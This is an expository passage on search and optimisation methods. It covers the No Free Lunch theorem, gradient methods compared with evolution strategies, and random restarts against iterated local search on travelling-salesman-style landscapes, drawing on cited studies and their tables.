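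Local search has an advantage over blind search only when it starts from a good candidate, because otherwise nearby candidates are no more likely to be improvements than distant ones. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (Wallace, 2021) extends the proof from a single step to a run of steps, but its model of local search has no local optima. The proofs therefore explain why local search beats blind search, but not how often it gets stuck.

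### A complete check on four points

Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, checked the tie on all 16 functions that give each of four candidates a score of 0 or 1. The algorithms were the 24 possible orders of evaluating the candidates, and the aim was to find a 0. Each order needed 30 evaluations in total over the 16 functions, counting four for the function that has no 0.

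Sroka's figures also show what happens on a smaller set, the eight functions whose score changes at most once along a row of the four candidates, such as 1100 or 0111.

| Order of evaluation | At most one change (8 functions) | Other functions (8) | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3 | 14 | 16 | 30 |

If the score changes at most once, any function that contains a 0 has one at an end of the row, so it helps to check both ends first. On the other eight functions, checking the ends first loses exactly what it gains on these.

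Sroka also built benchmarks by adding or subtracting pairs of the functions, and found groups of orders that did well and badly on the same combined functions. These results are compatible with the theorem because reordering the candidates turns each pair of functions into another pair in the benchmark. Functions with the same collection of scores therefore come up equally often, so every order must have the same total, even though orders differ on individual functions.

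### Gradients and continuous spaces

Gradient methods assume that the function has a slope and that the slope at a point predicts the scores nearby. Smooth functions aren't closed under permutation, since reassigning the scores of a smooth curve among the points of the line usually gives a function that jumps everywhere. Estimating the slope from two scores relies on the same assumption. If the score is 3 at point 8 and 6 at point 7, we can expect higher scores further left only if the function doesn't change direction too quickly.

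Researchers have disagreed about whether the theorem holds on continuous spaces. Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud concluded in *Continuous lunches are free!* (2007) that it doesn't, and that only a weaker form holds on countably infinite spaces, such as the whole numbers. In *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (2009), Rowe, Vose and Wright restated the theorem without probability and proved a version for sets of any size. They accepted Auger and Teytaud's conclusion for the probabilistic version, but attributed the failure to the use of probability rather than to the theorem itself.

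In *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, Vose (2015) traced the conflict to Auger and Teytaud's restriction to *measurable* functions, which are regular enough for probabilities and averages to make sense. Suppose such a function has high scores on one part of the line and low scores on the rest, and both parts have nonzero length. We can reassign its scores so that the high ones land on a set of points so irregular that it has no well-defined length. The new function isn't measurable, so no closed set of measurable functions can contain the original. This leaves only functions with the same score everywhere, except on a set of points with zero length.

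Alabert and colleagues reached a similar result using probability theory. They gave two kinds of random function on which all algorithms perform equally well. The first draws an independent score for every point on the real line, and the second gives every point the same random score. If the independent scores come from a bell curve, almost every such function is unbounded, so it has no maximum to find. If we also require measurability, essentially only the second kind remains. Alabert and colleagues also found a gap in Auger and Teytaud's proof, which they think confuses the randomness of the function with that of the algorithm, but they consider the theorem correct.

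The dispute is therefore about whether to count functions that no engineer would meet. In all these results, search algorithms tie on a continuous space only if the functions are too irregular to model anything or leave nothing to search for.

### Repeated evaluations

When repeated evaluations count, search algorithms no longer perform equally on average, as the earlier example of random picking showed. In *Beyond No Free Lunch*, Marshall and Hinton (2009) explain this in terms of closure, by treating a repeat as a visit to an extra copy of the candidate. If we add a copy of A to the candidates A, B and C, the copy always has the same score as A. There are therefore still only eight functions, although four candidates with two possible scores allow sixteen. Any function that gives A a 1 and its copy a 0 is missing, so the set is no longer closed.

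Marshall and Hinton also proved that, on any set of problems, enumeration (checking candidates in a random order without repeats) does at least as well, on average, as a randomly chosen method that rechecks some candidates. They conclude that if a method beats enumeration on one set of problems, we should expect it to lose to enumeration on another set whose relationship to the first is unknown.

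Their proof compares algorithms picked at random, so it doesn't cover a hill climber that someone chose because neighbours have similar scores.

### Functions with short descriptions

Everitt and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution with one that favours simple functions. They assume that an unknown computer program generated the function, and that coin flips determined each bit of the program. Each function then has a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each extra bit halves the probability. This is the *universal distribution*. Most functions have no description much shorter than a full list of their scores, so the uniform distribution puts nearly all its weight on functions that look random. The universal distribution puts more weight on functions with a pattern.

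Algorithms perform differently under this distribution once the search space is large enough. Consider functions on a million candidates that give one candidate a 1 and all the others a 0. A short program can generate the function if the 1 is at the first candidate, but it typically needs about 20 more bits if the 1 is at an arbitrary position. The two functions have the same collection of scores but different probabilities, which violates Igel and Toussaint's condition for all algorithms to perform equally well.

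The gain is limited. Everitt and colleagues proved that for every algorithm, the expected number of evaluations needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the size of the search space. This is because of these same functions, known as *needles in a haystack*. They all have short descriptions, so their total probability doesn't shrink to zero as the space grows. When the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, every algorithm has to check about half the space on average, because finding a 0 doesn't help locate the 1.

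This limit matters little in practice, because its constant factor may be tiny. Everitt and colleagues note that for an algorithm with a 100-bit description, one version of the constant is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the bound then guarantees only that the search takes at least one evaluation. The result does show that a simple function can still be hard to search, so the claim that neighbouring candidates have similar scores is a stronger defence of search methods than the claim that real problems are simple.

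### Does the theorem matter in practice?

McDermott defends a version of the view that the theorem hardly applies to real problems, in a paper on when and why researchers can ignore it. The case for this view rests on the results above. The sets of problems people work on are almost certainly not closed under permutation, neighbours usually have similar scores, and common methods already exploit this by making small changes to good candidates. Igel and Toussaint are more cautious. They write that breaking the theorem's condition makes a "free appetizer" possible but doesn't give a free lunch.

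Culberson gives a different reason not to worry about the No Free Lunch theorem. The standard conjectures of complexity theory restrict what evolutionary algorithms can achieve much more than the theorem does. If those conjectures are true, no method can quickly find the best route for every instance of the travelling salesman problem, even though the problem has plenty of structure and the method can use all the distances.

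Wolpert and Macready take the opposing view that structure justifies a method only if you know what the structure is and build it into the method. Serafino (2013) similarly concludes in *No Free Lunch Theorem and Bayesian probability theory* that anyone doing black-box optimisation has to choose a distribution over functions, whether or not they write it down.

*What the No Free Lunch Theorems Really Mean* (Wolpert, 2012) applies the point to track records. Suppose Professor Smith's search algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most past problems. To predict that Smith will keep winning, we have to assume something about which problems come next. Otherwise, the possible worlds in which Jones starts to win balance those in which Smith keeps winning.

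Wolpert also concedes that no scientist would bet on such a reversal. Scientists routinely choose between theories by testing them on new data, and he says this habit must correspond to some assumption about the world, though nobody can easily write it down. This concession brings the two sides close to agreement. If you accept that assumption, you can choose a method by testing it on problems from the same source as the ones you will face. A haulage firm can compare two methods on last month's deliveries and expect the result to hold next month. Better results on ten standard test functions are weaker evidence, because it is unclear how those functions relate to the firm's deliveries.

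The general claim that real problems are smooth does little to help choose between evolutionary search and gradient ascent, because small mutations and gradient steps both benefit from smoothness. Both versions of the small landscape obey the step limit of 4, yet evolutionary search did better on the original and gradient ascent did better after two of the peaks changed height.

To choose between evolutionary search and repeated stochastic gradient ascent, it is useful to know where the highest peak lies relative to the other peaks and the starting points. Evolutionary search was the better choice on only one of the two landscapes, so the claim that real problems escape the theorem is not enough reason to choose it.

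## When is the gradient the better guide?

To reach the highest peak, a search has to find the right hill and then climb it. On a single smooth hill, only the climbing matters, and gradient ascent usually needs far fewer evaluations than evolutionary search. The gap grows with d, the number of coordinates in a candidate.

### What a gradient costs

An evaluation returns one number, while a gradient contains d numbers, one slope for each coordinate. *Finite differences* estimates these slopes by evaluating the current point, then nudging each coordinate in turn and evaluating again, which takes d + 1 evaluations. If f is a computer program, *reverse-mode differentiation*, which machine-learning researchers call *backpropagation*, computes all d slopes exactly, using a small multiple of the computation needed for one evaluation. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov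 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, the multiple depends on which basic operations the program uses, but not on d.

The method works backwards through the program. Suppose f multiplies the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5.

1. Run the program and store the intermediate results: 2 × 3 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24 and 24 × 5 = 120.
2. Start with the last multiplication, 24 × 5. The slope for the 5 is 24, and the slope for the intermediate result 24 is 5.
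3. Go back to 6 × 4. The slope for the 4 is 5 × 6 = 30, and the slope for the 6 is 5 × 4 = 20.
4. Go back to 2 × 3. The slope for the 2 is 20 × 3 = 60, and the slope for the 3 is 20 × 2 = 40.

The program takes three multiplications and the backward pass takes four more. For a product of a thousand numbers, the total is 2,995 multiplications, compared with 999,999 for finite differences.

Reverse mode's main drawback is memory, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing only some of them and recomputing the rest saves memory but takes more time. Reverse mode also needs the code that computes the score, so it doesn't work if the score comes from a physical measurement or from a simulator whose code isn't available.

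### What it costs to have only scores

Without a gradient, a search can still estimate the slope in a random direction. Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny analysed a method of this kind in a 2011 preprint. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u, with an independent bell-curve number for each coordinate.
2. Evaluate f at the current point x and at x + μu, where μ is small.
3. Move along u by an amount proportional to (f(x + μu) − f(x))/μ.

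The moves point along the gradient on average, but each one is mostly noise. The squared length of each gradient estimate is about d times that of the true gradient. With d = 1,000, a typical estimate is about 32 times too long and nearly at right angles to the gradient. The step size therefore has to be about d times smaller, and the search needs about d times as many steps.

The same factor of d appears in the guarantees for a dome-shaped hill. Let R be the distance from the starting point to the top, L a limit on how quickly the slope changes, and ε the acceptable shortfall in score. Gradient ascent needs on the order of LR²/ε gradients, and the random-direction method needs on the order of d × LR²/ε evaluations. Accelerated versions, which use a form of momentum, reduce these to √(LR²/ε) and d√(LR²/ε).

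Methods that use only scores cannot avoid the factor of d in general. *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) proves that any such method that works reliably on every such hill needs at least on the order of d × min(d, √(LR²/ε)) evaluations. This bound never exceeds the order of d² because a quadratic hill has only (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 unknown coefficients. With d = 1,000, 501,501 evaluations determine the whole hill, however accurate the answer has to be. Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of evaluations. For example, a limit on the sum of the coordinate differences between the start and the top, rather than on the straight-line distance, can reduce the factor from d to about √d.

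Most evolutionary methods use even less information, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms* (Teytaud and Gelly, 2006) shows how this limits their speed. Each comparison has two outcomes, so c comparisons can lead to at most 2ᶜ different answers. In d dimensions, halving the permitted distance to the top multiplies the number of places to tell apart by 2ᵈ, which takes d more comparisons. With d = 1,000, a method that only compares scores needs at least about 1,000 comparisons to halve its distance from the top, however simple the hill. This limit doesn't apply to gradient methods, because a gradient carries much more than one bit.

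A large population doesn't help much. Suppose we evaluate 1,000 children of one parent in parallel. Picking the best child gives about 10 bits of information, so the strategy still needs about 100 generations to halve the distance.

### A round hill in 1,000 dimensions

Suppose the score is f(x) = −|x − x*|², where x* is the top, and the search starts 1,000 units away. The gradient, 2(x* − x), points straight at the top, so one step with a step size of 0.5 lands on it. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, so 41% of the original distance is left after four steps.

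The (1+1) evolution strategy adds a normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to each coordinate and keeps the new point if it scores higher than the old one. At this distance from the top, the best σ is 1.224, which makes a typical mutation about 39 units long. Nearly all of that length is at right angles to the direction of the top.

- By Pythagoras' theorem, the sideways part puts the child about 0.75 units further from the top.
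- The part towards the top is a random number with standard deviation 1.224. The child is closer only if this number exceeds 0.75, which happens 27% of the time.
- If we count failures as zero, the average gain is 0.2025 units per evaluation.

Larger mutations fail more often, and smaller ones gain too little when they succeed. Agapie (2022), in *Evolution Strategies under the 1/5 Success Rule*, gives the general formula for large d. If s = σd/R, then each evaluation reduces the distance by an average fraction φ/d, where

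φ = (s/√(2π)) e^(−s²/8) − (s²/2)(1 − Φ(s/2)),

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve number is below z. The formula peaks at s = 1.224, where φ = 0.2025. Halving the distance therefore takes about ln 2 × 1,000/0.2025, or 3,420 evaluations, provided σ shrinks in step with the distance.

The distance from the top is unknown in a real search, so σ can't be set this way. Rechenberg's *1/5 rule* increases σ when more than a fifth of recent mutations have succeeded and reduces it when fewer have. This keeps s near 1.68, where φ = 0.188, and raises the number of evaluations to about 3,690.

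| Method | Cost with d = 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient step of the right length | One gradient | Reaches the top |
| Finite differences, two evaluations per coordinate | 2,000 evaluations | Reaches the top after one step |
| Random-direction estimates, best step size | About 2,800 evaluations | Halves the distance |
| (1+1) strategy, best σ | About 3,420 evaluations | Halves the distance |
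| (1+1) strategy, 1/5 rule | About 3,690 evaluations | Halves the distance |

The evolution strategy performs worse here than even methods that use only scores, because it ignores the size of score differences. Finite differences do especially well because they give exact slopes on a quadratic hill.

The formula also works on a less artificial problem. Shir (2026), in *The Quantum Sphere*, tested the 1/5 rule on a landscape from laser physics, where the candidates are settings that shape a light pulse. Near the top, the strategy climbed at 88% to 96% of the speed the round-hill formula predicts. Shir also proved that directions with no effect on the score don't slow the strategy down. If only 100 of 1,000 directions matter, the search takes about a tenth as long as it would if they all did.

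### Stretched hills

Many hills are much steeper in some directions than in others. The *condition number*, κ, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For example, f(x, y) = −(50x² + 0.5y²) has κ = 100, and its slopes are −100x and −y. With a step size of 0.01, gradient ascent reaches x = 0 in one step but removes only 1% of y each time, so halving y takes 69 steps. With a step size above 0.02, x overshoots 0 by more at every step. In general, the number of steps grows in proportion to κ, or to √κ with acceleration.

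Evolution strategies also slow down on stretched hills. Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES on Locally Strongly Convex and Lipschitz Smooth*, describe an earlier result for a hill where half the directions are κ times as steep as the other half. On this hill, the number of evaluations the (1+1) strategy needs to halve the shortfall in score grows in proportion to d × κ. Stretching the hill therefore slows plain gradient ascent and the evolution strategy by similar factors, so gradient ascent keeps its advantage.

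The gradient's lead shrinks if only a few directions are steep. For quadratic hills, Morinaga and colleagues' upper bound on the evolution strategy's evaluations grows with the sum of all the curvatures divided by the smallest. If one direction out of 1,000 has 100 times the curvature of the others, this ratio is 1,099, compared with 1,000 on a round hill. Plain gradient ascent slows down much more, because that one direction limits its step size. Even so, 69 gradient steps take only as much compute as a few hundred evaluations, while the evolution strategy needs thousands.

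### When evolution becomes gradient ascent

The random-direction method resembles an evolution strategy because it mutates a candidate and moves according to the change in score. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that an evolution strategy proposed in 2017 for reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, uses the same gradient estimate. When the mutations aren't tiny, the method estimates the gradient of a smoothed copy of f, which may have fewer small ripples.

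Selection alone also follows the gradient if the mutations are small enough. When the slope is nearly constant over the length of one mutation, about half of all mutations score higher, and their sideways parts cancel out on average. So a hill climber that keeps every improvement moves straight uphill on average, by about 0.4σ per evaluation, however steep the slope is.

If the chance of keeping a mutation instead rises in proportion to its gain, the average move is proportional to the slope, as in gradient ascent. Individual mutations are random, which adds noise like that in stochastic gradient ascent. One class of evolutionary algorithms, based on the Gillespie–Orr model of natural evolution, is formally equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in certain settings.

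Such equivalences need strong assumptions. The simplest version assumes a fixed objective function, candidates that are lists of real numbers, tiny mutations with no preferred direction, a population of one or two, and no recombination. These assumptions rule out the long jump between two parents that took the evolutionary run to the middle hill on the small landscape. Under them, evolutionary search is a noisy gradient method that needs many more evaluations as d grows. It can be the better choice only if the true gradient is unavailable or unhelpful.

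### When the slope doesn't help

The gradient is zero on a plateau. Suppose f is 0 for x < 5 and 1 for x ≥ 5. Gradient ascent from x = 3 never moves. A mutation with σ = 1 reaches 5 with probability 2.3%, so a hill climber that stays at 3 until it succeeds needs about 44 evaluations on average. With σ = 2, the probability is 16% and the average is about 6. Objective functions that count things, such as the number of deliveries that arrive on time, often have plateaus.

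Mutations don't help if the plateau is much wider than the mutation steps. In Shir's laser problem, random starting points typically land on a plateau far from the top, and the guarantees for gradient descent and the evolution strategy both apply only near the top. Shir lists escaping the plateau as an open problem.

Jumps in the score can make the slope point the wrong way. Suppose a firm earns 3 for each full truckload it sends and pays 1 per truckload to store whatever is left over. With 4.5 truckloads of goods, it scores 12 − 0.5 = 11.5. Between jumps, adding a little more only increases the storage bill, so the slope is always −1. Gradient ascent reduces the quantity to 4 and then to 3.9, where the score is 9 − 0.9 = 8.1. A mutation to 5.1 scores 15 − 0.1 = 14.9, and selection keeps it.

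Evolution strategies can handle jumps because they don't need a slope. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) bases its analysis on the probability that a mutation scores at least as well as its parent, which is also defined for functions with jumps. But if the mutations are much smaller than a truckload, a hill climber gets stuck at 4, because every nearby quantity scores less.

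Kinks, where the slope changes suddenly but the score doesn't, are less of a problem. Reverse-mode differentiation can return a wrong slope exactly at a kink, but Gasnikov and colleagues report that the stochastic gradient method still provably converges when it uses that output.

A gradient can also be correct and still useless. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes this failure in chaotic systems, where small differences grow quickly. It occurs in physics simulations, neural networks that process long sequences, and the training of learned optimisers. The paper traces it to the *Jacobian*, the table of rates at which each output of a step changes with each input.

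Suppose each step of a simulation enlarges a small difference by 10%. After 200 steps, the difference is about 190 million times larger, so the final score can have a slope of that size. If the score always lies between 0 and 1, it can keep that slope for only about five billionths of a unit, which is far shorter than any practical gradient step.

Practitioners can limit the size of the gradient or differentiate through only part of the simulation. A third remedy, according to He's (2021) report on the paper, is to estimate the gradient with black-box methods. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the mutation scale μ is 0.1, the estimated slope along a random direction can't exceed 10, however long the simulation runs. These methods need more evaluations as the number of parameters d grows, so they work best when a long simulation depends on few parameters.

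## When are random restarts enough, and when do they fail?

With a good gradient, each run takes little compute, but it still climbs whichever hill it starts on. On a landscape with many hills, the total compute also depends on how many runs it takes before one reaches the highest peak.

### The arithmetic of restarts

Suppose each run ends at the highest peak with probability p, independently of earlier runs. The first success then takes 1/p runs on average. On the small landscape with three equal basins, p is 1/3 and the average is three runs. If each run takes c evaluations, the search takes c/p evaluations on average.

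Individual searches vary widely around this average. With p = 1/100, the average is 100 runs, but 37% of searches have still not succeeded after 100 runs, and 5% have not succeeded after 299. Failed runs don't shorten the expected wait, which is still another 100 runs after 100 failures.

The formula also gives a baseline for judging other methods. If a restart takes 400 evaluations and succeeds 5% of the time, the search takes 8,000 evaluations on average. An evolutionary run that takes 10,000 evaluations is worse even if it always succeeds. A method that uses more evaluations per run is worth using only if it raises p by a larger factor than it raises c.

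### Peaks that have nothing in common

*When Hillclimbers Beat Genetic Algorithms in Multimodal Optimization* (Lobo and Bazargani, 2015) compares restarts with genetic algorithms on landscapes whose peaks are random 100-bit strings. A string's score is the fraction of its bits that match the nearest peak, multiplied by that peak's height. For example, a string that matches its nearest peak on 80 bits scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if the peak's height is 0.5.

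The hill climber tries single-bit changes in random order, takes the first one that raises the score, and restarts when no change helps. A random 100-bit string differs from the nearest of 20 peaks on about 41 bits. When k bits are wrong, a random change corrects one of them with probability k/100, so the next improvement takes about 100/k tries. The last wrong bit takes about 100 tries, and a whole climb takes about 430 evaluations.

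The table gives averages over 100 searches. In the equal-height columns, the goal was to reach one particular peak. In the others, the heights ranged evenly from 0.5 to 1 and the goal was to reach the highest peak.

| Peaks | Runs, equal heights | Evaluations | Runs, unequal heights | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.2 | 9,198 | 14.4 | 6,206 |
| 40 | 37.4 | 16,032 | 23.8 | 10,189 |
| 80 | 82.4 | 34,967 | 37.1 | 15,749 |
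| 160 | 166.9 | 70,519 | 83.1 | 35,156 |
| 320 | 342.6 | 143,227 | 171.5 | 71,864 |

If n peaks have equal heights, a run is about equally likely to end on any of them, so the chance p of reaching a particular peak is about 1/n, and finding it takes about n runs on average. If the heights differ, the highest peak takes fewer runs because it has a larger basin. Its basin is larger because a climber near the border between two basins can raise its score by crossing to the side of the higher peak.

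A plain genetic algorithm tends to gather its whole population on one peak, so Lobo and Bazargani tested three algorithms that preserve diversity.

- In *restricted tournament selection*, a child competes for its place only with the most similar of several randomly chosen members. A group on one peak is then less likely to displace a group on another.
- A variant of this method also chooses similar candidates as parents, so that crossover usually combines two strings on the same peak.
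- The last algorithm has no crossover. Each member competes only with a mutated copy of itself, which amounts to running many hill climbers side by side.

For each algorithm, they looked for the smallest population that reached the goal in all 100 runs, with a limit of 5 million evaluations per run. Restarted hill climbing needed fewer evaluations than any of the three, both to find the highest peak and to find every peak. It found all 80 equal peaks in about 175,000 evaluations on average. Restricted tournament selection failed to find all 40 peaks within 5 million evaluations, and the variant with similar parents failed to find all 80.

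The test may exaggerate the gap. A restarted climber stops as soon as it succeeds, while the genetic algorithms had to use populations large enough never to fail. A smaller population that sometimes failed and restarted might have needed less computation on average.

A fourth algorithm did beat the restarts at finding all the peaks. Before each round of breeding, it grouped its population by nearest peak, and only members of the same group could compete and mate. Each group has only one hill to climb, and crossover between strings on the same hill climbs it quickly. But the grouping requires knowing the positions of all the peaks, which the search is supposed to discover. Lobo and Bazargani present this idealised algorithm as an estimate of the best that any evolutionary algorithm could do on these problems.

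The practical algorithms lost because the peaks are independent random strings, so finding one gives no information about where the others are. *On the utility of the multimodal problem generator* (Lobo and Lima, 2006) describes the task as looking for a peak in a haystack. Two random peaks differ on about 50 of their 100 bits. Uniform crossover between them produces a child that agrees with each on about 75 bits, so it scores about 0.75 while both parents score 1, and selection discards it. To jump from one peak to another, mutation would have to flip exactly the bits that differ, which has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ if each bit flips 1% of the time.

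The population therefore has to contain a good representative of the highest peak from the start, and selection has to keep it. Suppose one string is 38 bits from a peak of height 1 and another is 35 bits from a peak of height 0.96. They score 0.62 and 0.624, so selection favors the second string even though its peak is lower. In one run by Lobo and Lima with 100 peaks and a population of 100, every member was on the eighth-highest peak by generation 16, and the search stayed there. Lobo and Lima conclude that the population has to grow at least in proportion to the number of peaks. Random restarts also need more runs as the number of peaks grows, but you don't have to choose the number of runs in advance.

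Lobo and Bazargani suspect that the problems where restarts work well are the easiest of all problems with many peaks. They expect restarts to fail badly when millions of local maxima surround the global ones, and they say that starting from scratch is a poor strategy when the peaks are related.

### Why restarts fail on large problems

On the randomly placed peaks, restarts are practical because there are only a few hundred. In many practical problems, the number of local maxima grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Restarts then rarely find the best peak, or even one much better than average.

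Suppose a problem has N independent parts, and a local search is equally likely to solve each part well, for 1 point, or badly, for 0 points. The total score averages N/2, with a standard deviation of √N/2, which grows much more slowly. The best of 1,000 independent runs is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the average.

| Parts | Average score | Standard deviation | Best of 1,000 runs | Best as a share of the maximum |
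|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 66 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 5,162 | 51.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 501,621 | 50.2% |

With a million parts, a thousand restarts are hardly better than one. Even with only 10,000 parts, reaching 66% would take more than 10²⁰⁰ runs. Good solutions exist, but independent runs almost never find them, because each run has to get an unusual number of parts right by luck.

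*A New Adaptive Multi-Start Technique for Combinatorial Global Optimizations* (Boese, Kahng and Muddu, 1994) called this effect the "central limit catastrophe", after the theorem that sums of many independent parts follow a bell curve. Real problems don't split into fully independent parts, but the travelling salesman problem comes close, since the best way to connect the cities in one corner of a map depends little on the cities in the opposite corner.

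Tayarani-N. and Prügel-Bennett, in *An Analysis of the Fitness Landscape of Travelling Salesman Problem*, measured p directly. They used 3-opt, a local search that replaces up to three legs of a tour at a time. On one map with 50 random cities, 16.7% of 100,000 runs ended at the best tour found, so finding that tour takes about six runs on average. As the number of cities rose from 20 to 80, p fell exponentially. If the trend continues, p is about 6 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000 cities, and finding the best tour would take more than 10²² runs on average. They warn that an extrapolation this long can't be precise.

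The success of random restarts depends on whether better solutions have larger basins, as well as on problem size. On the 50-city map, shorter tours had much larger basins, which helped the restarts. In a scheduling problem with 50 tasks, basin size was almost unrelated to score, and on average only 4 runs in 100,000 reached the best solution found.

Restarts also give diminishing returns. Suppose the proportion of runs that end within a fraction ε of the best obtainable score is roughly ε^ψ, where ψ depends on the problem. The best of n runs is then near the point where ε^ψ = 1/n, so the remaining gap is about n^(−1/ψ). Halving the gap therefore takes 2^ψ times as many runs, which is about a thousand times as many if ψ is 10.

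In *Curse of Scale-Freeness*, Masuyama, Dan and Umetani (2022) derived a law of this kind and found the same pattern in a million restarts on each of 100 random maps with 1,000 cities. They also tried five standard problems with 11,849 to 18,512 cities, using *Lin–Kernighan*, a stronger local search that varies how many legs it replaces in one move. After a million restarts, the best tours were still more than 1% longer than the shortest possible tour.

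A pilot run can show whether restarts are likely to be enough. A run of 100 restarts has at least a 95% chance of finding any given peak whose basin covers at least 3% of the starting points. If several restarts reach the same best end point, any better peak they missed probably has a small basin. If all 100 end points are different and their scores are close together, the search probably needs a method that learns from earlier runs.

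### The big valley

Such a method needs local maxima that are related. Boese and colleagues looked for this in the travelling salesman problem, using *2-opt*, a local search that replaces two legs of a tour at a time. They placed 100 cities at random in a square and ran the search from 2,500 random tours, and every run ended at a different local optimum.

The distance between two tours is the number of legs in one that are missing from the other. Two random tours of 100 cities share about two legs, so they are about 98 apart. But all the local optima were within 48 of the best one, so each shared at least 52 legs with it. Fewer than 1 in 10⁶⁰ of all tours are that close to it.

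Shorter tours also tended to be closer to the best tour and, on average, to the other local optima. Boese and colleagues call this arrangement a "big valley" because the aim is to minimise length. If the aim were to maximise a score, it would be a broad mountain covered in small peaks, with the highest near the middle. They found the same correlation when dividing a network into two equal halves with as few links as possible between them, although the local optima there were less confined to one region.

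They used the valley in a method called *adaptive multi-start*:

1. Spend half the budget on local searches from random tours.
2. Take the ten best local optima found so far and give each leg a weight from 0 to 1, according to how many of the ten contain it. Shorter tours count slightly more.
3. Build a new starting tour by considering the legs in order of weight. Include each leg that still fits with probability e^(w−1), where w is its weight, and fill the gaps with random legs.
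4. Run the local search ten times from this tour, trying changes in a different random order each time.
5. Update the ten best and go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Step 3 always includes a leg that appears in all ten tours if it fits, and includes one that appears in five about 61% of the time. This is effectively evolutionary search, with ten parents for each child and a local search after each recombination.

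On 50 random maps of 100 cities, 50 adaptive searches matched about 440 random restarts, and 100 matched about 1,500. An estimated 5,700 or more restarts would be needed to match 200 adaptive searches, but this is an extrapolation, since each map had only 3,000 random restarts. Part of this gain doesn't require learning. When each restart began from a tour built by always going to the nearest unvisited city, about 830 restarts matched the 200 adaptive searches.

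The gain is probably larger than these counts suggest, because an adaptive search also starts each climb closer to where it ends. A random starting tour differs on about 98 of its 100 legs from the local optimum it leads to, and is no closer to that optimum than to any other. A starting tour built from good tours differs from its end point on only about 10 legs.

### Iterated local search

A method can also use a big valley without keeping a population. *Iterated local search* keeps one local optimum and searches near it. Lourenço, Martin and Stützle, in *Iterated Local Search*, give the general procedure:

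1. Run a local search from some starting point and keep the end point.
2. Change the end point at random by more than the local search can easily undo. This change is known as a *kick*.
3. Run the local search again from the changed point.
4. Keep the new end point if it is better. Otherwise, go back to the old one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

In effect, this is hill climbing in which every step goes from one local optimum to another.

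The N-part problem shows why this helps. Suppose there are 100 parts and each kick disturbs one of them at random, after which the local search settles it well or badly with equal probability. The search keeps improvements and rejects changes that lower the score. Starting with about 50 badly settled parts, it needs about 900 kicks on average to settle all 100 well. With random restarts, all 100 parts have to settle well in the same run, which takes 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) runs on average.

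For the travelling salesman problem, the usual kick is the *double bridge*, which cuts a tour into four pieces and joins them in a different order. It changes only four legs, so a good tour stays fairly good, but common local searches can't easily reverse it. Lourenço and colleagues compared it with random restarts, giving each method 120 seconds on the same computer with 3-opt as the local search. The last three columns show how much longer the tours were than the shortest possible tour, averaged over ten runs. Iterated local search continued either from the newest local optimum every time or from the better of the old and new ones.

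| Cities | Local searches, restarts | Local searches, iterated | Excess, restarts | Excess, continue from newest | Excess, continue from better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17,507 | 56,186 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 783 | 1,340 | 21,937 | 2.46% | 1.37% | 0.12% |
| 2,392 | 216 | 15,324 | 4.38% | 2.29% | 0.54% |
| 5,915 | 34 | 8,820 | 6.90% | 2.13% | 0.66% |

Random restarts are enough for a traveling salesman problem with 100 cities, but with 5,915 cities, iterated local search gets about ten times closer to the shortest tour, partly because each of its local searches takes less time. It starts each search by making a small random change, called a kick, to an existing tour, so the search repairs only a small part of the tour. A random tour needs a number of repairs that grows with the number of cities. Iterated local search therefore ran about 260 times as many local searches in the same time.

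The gain comes partly from speed and partly from the choice of which tour to continue from. On 5,915 cities, the excess was 2.13% when each kick started from the newest local optimum and 0.66% when it started from the better of the old and new optima. We'd expect this in a big valley, where better tours tend to lie near good ones.

Iterated local search can also be worse than random restarts. Lourenço and colleagues tested it on the *quadratic assignment problem*, which asks how to place facilities so that those with heavy traffic between them are close together. On a problem with 30 facilities, kicks that moved three of them left an average excess cost of 2.51, compared with 0.77 for restarts. The search kept returning to the same region. Kicks that moved three-quarters of the facilities reduced the excess to 0. Small kicks also reduced it to 0 if the search continued from the newest solution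 even when it was worse, or started again from scratch after a long period without progress. The best kick size varied a lot from problem to problem.

Returns still diminish with larger budgets. On the five problems with more than 11,000 cities, Masuyama and colleagues found that a million rounds of iterated local search brought the excess below 0.5% on all five and below 0.1% on some. Progress then slowed much as it had for random restarts, and no run found the shortest tour.

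### Several funnels

Ochoa and Veerapen, in *Deconstructing the Big Valley Search Space Hypothesis*, found that iterated local search often misses the global optimum, which it should reach almost every time if the landscape were one big valley. They ran it 100 times on each of four standard problems with 532 to 666 cities, using Lin–Kernighan and double-bridge kicks. They recorded every local optimum, linked two of them if a kick and a local search had led from one to the other, and counted the separate clusters.

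| Problem | Runs that found the shortest tour | Clusters | Rank by size of the cluster with the shortest tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 574 holes to drill | 47% | 8 | 1st |
| 532 US cities | 6% | 6 | 1st |
| 666 world cities | 4% | 53 | 4th |
| 575 points on a distorted grid | 1% | 69 | 60th |

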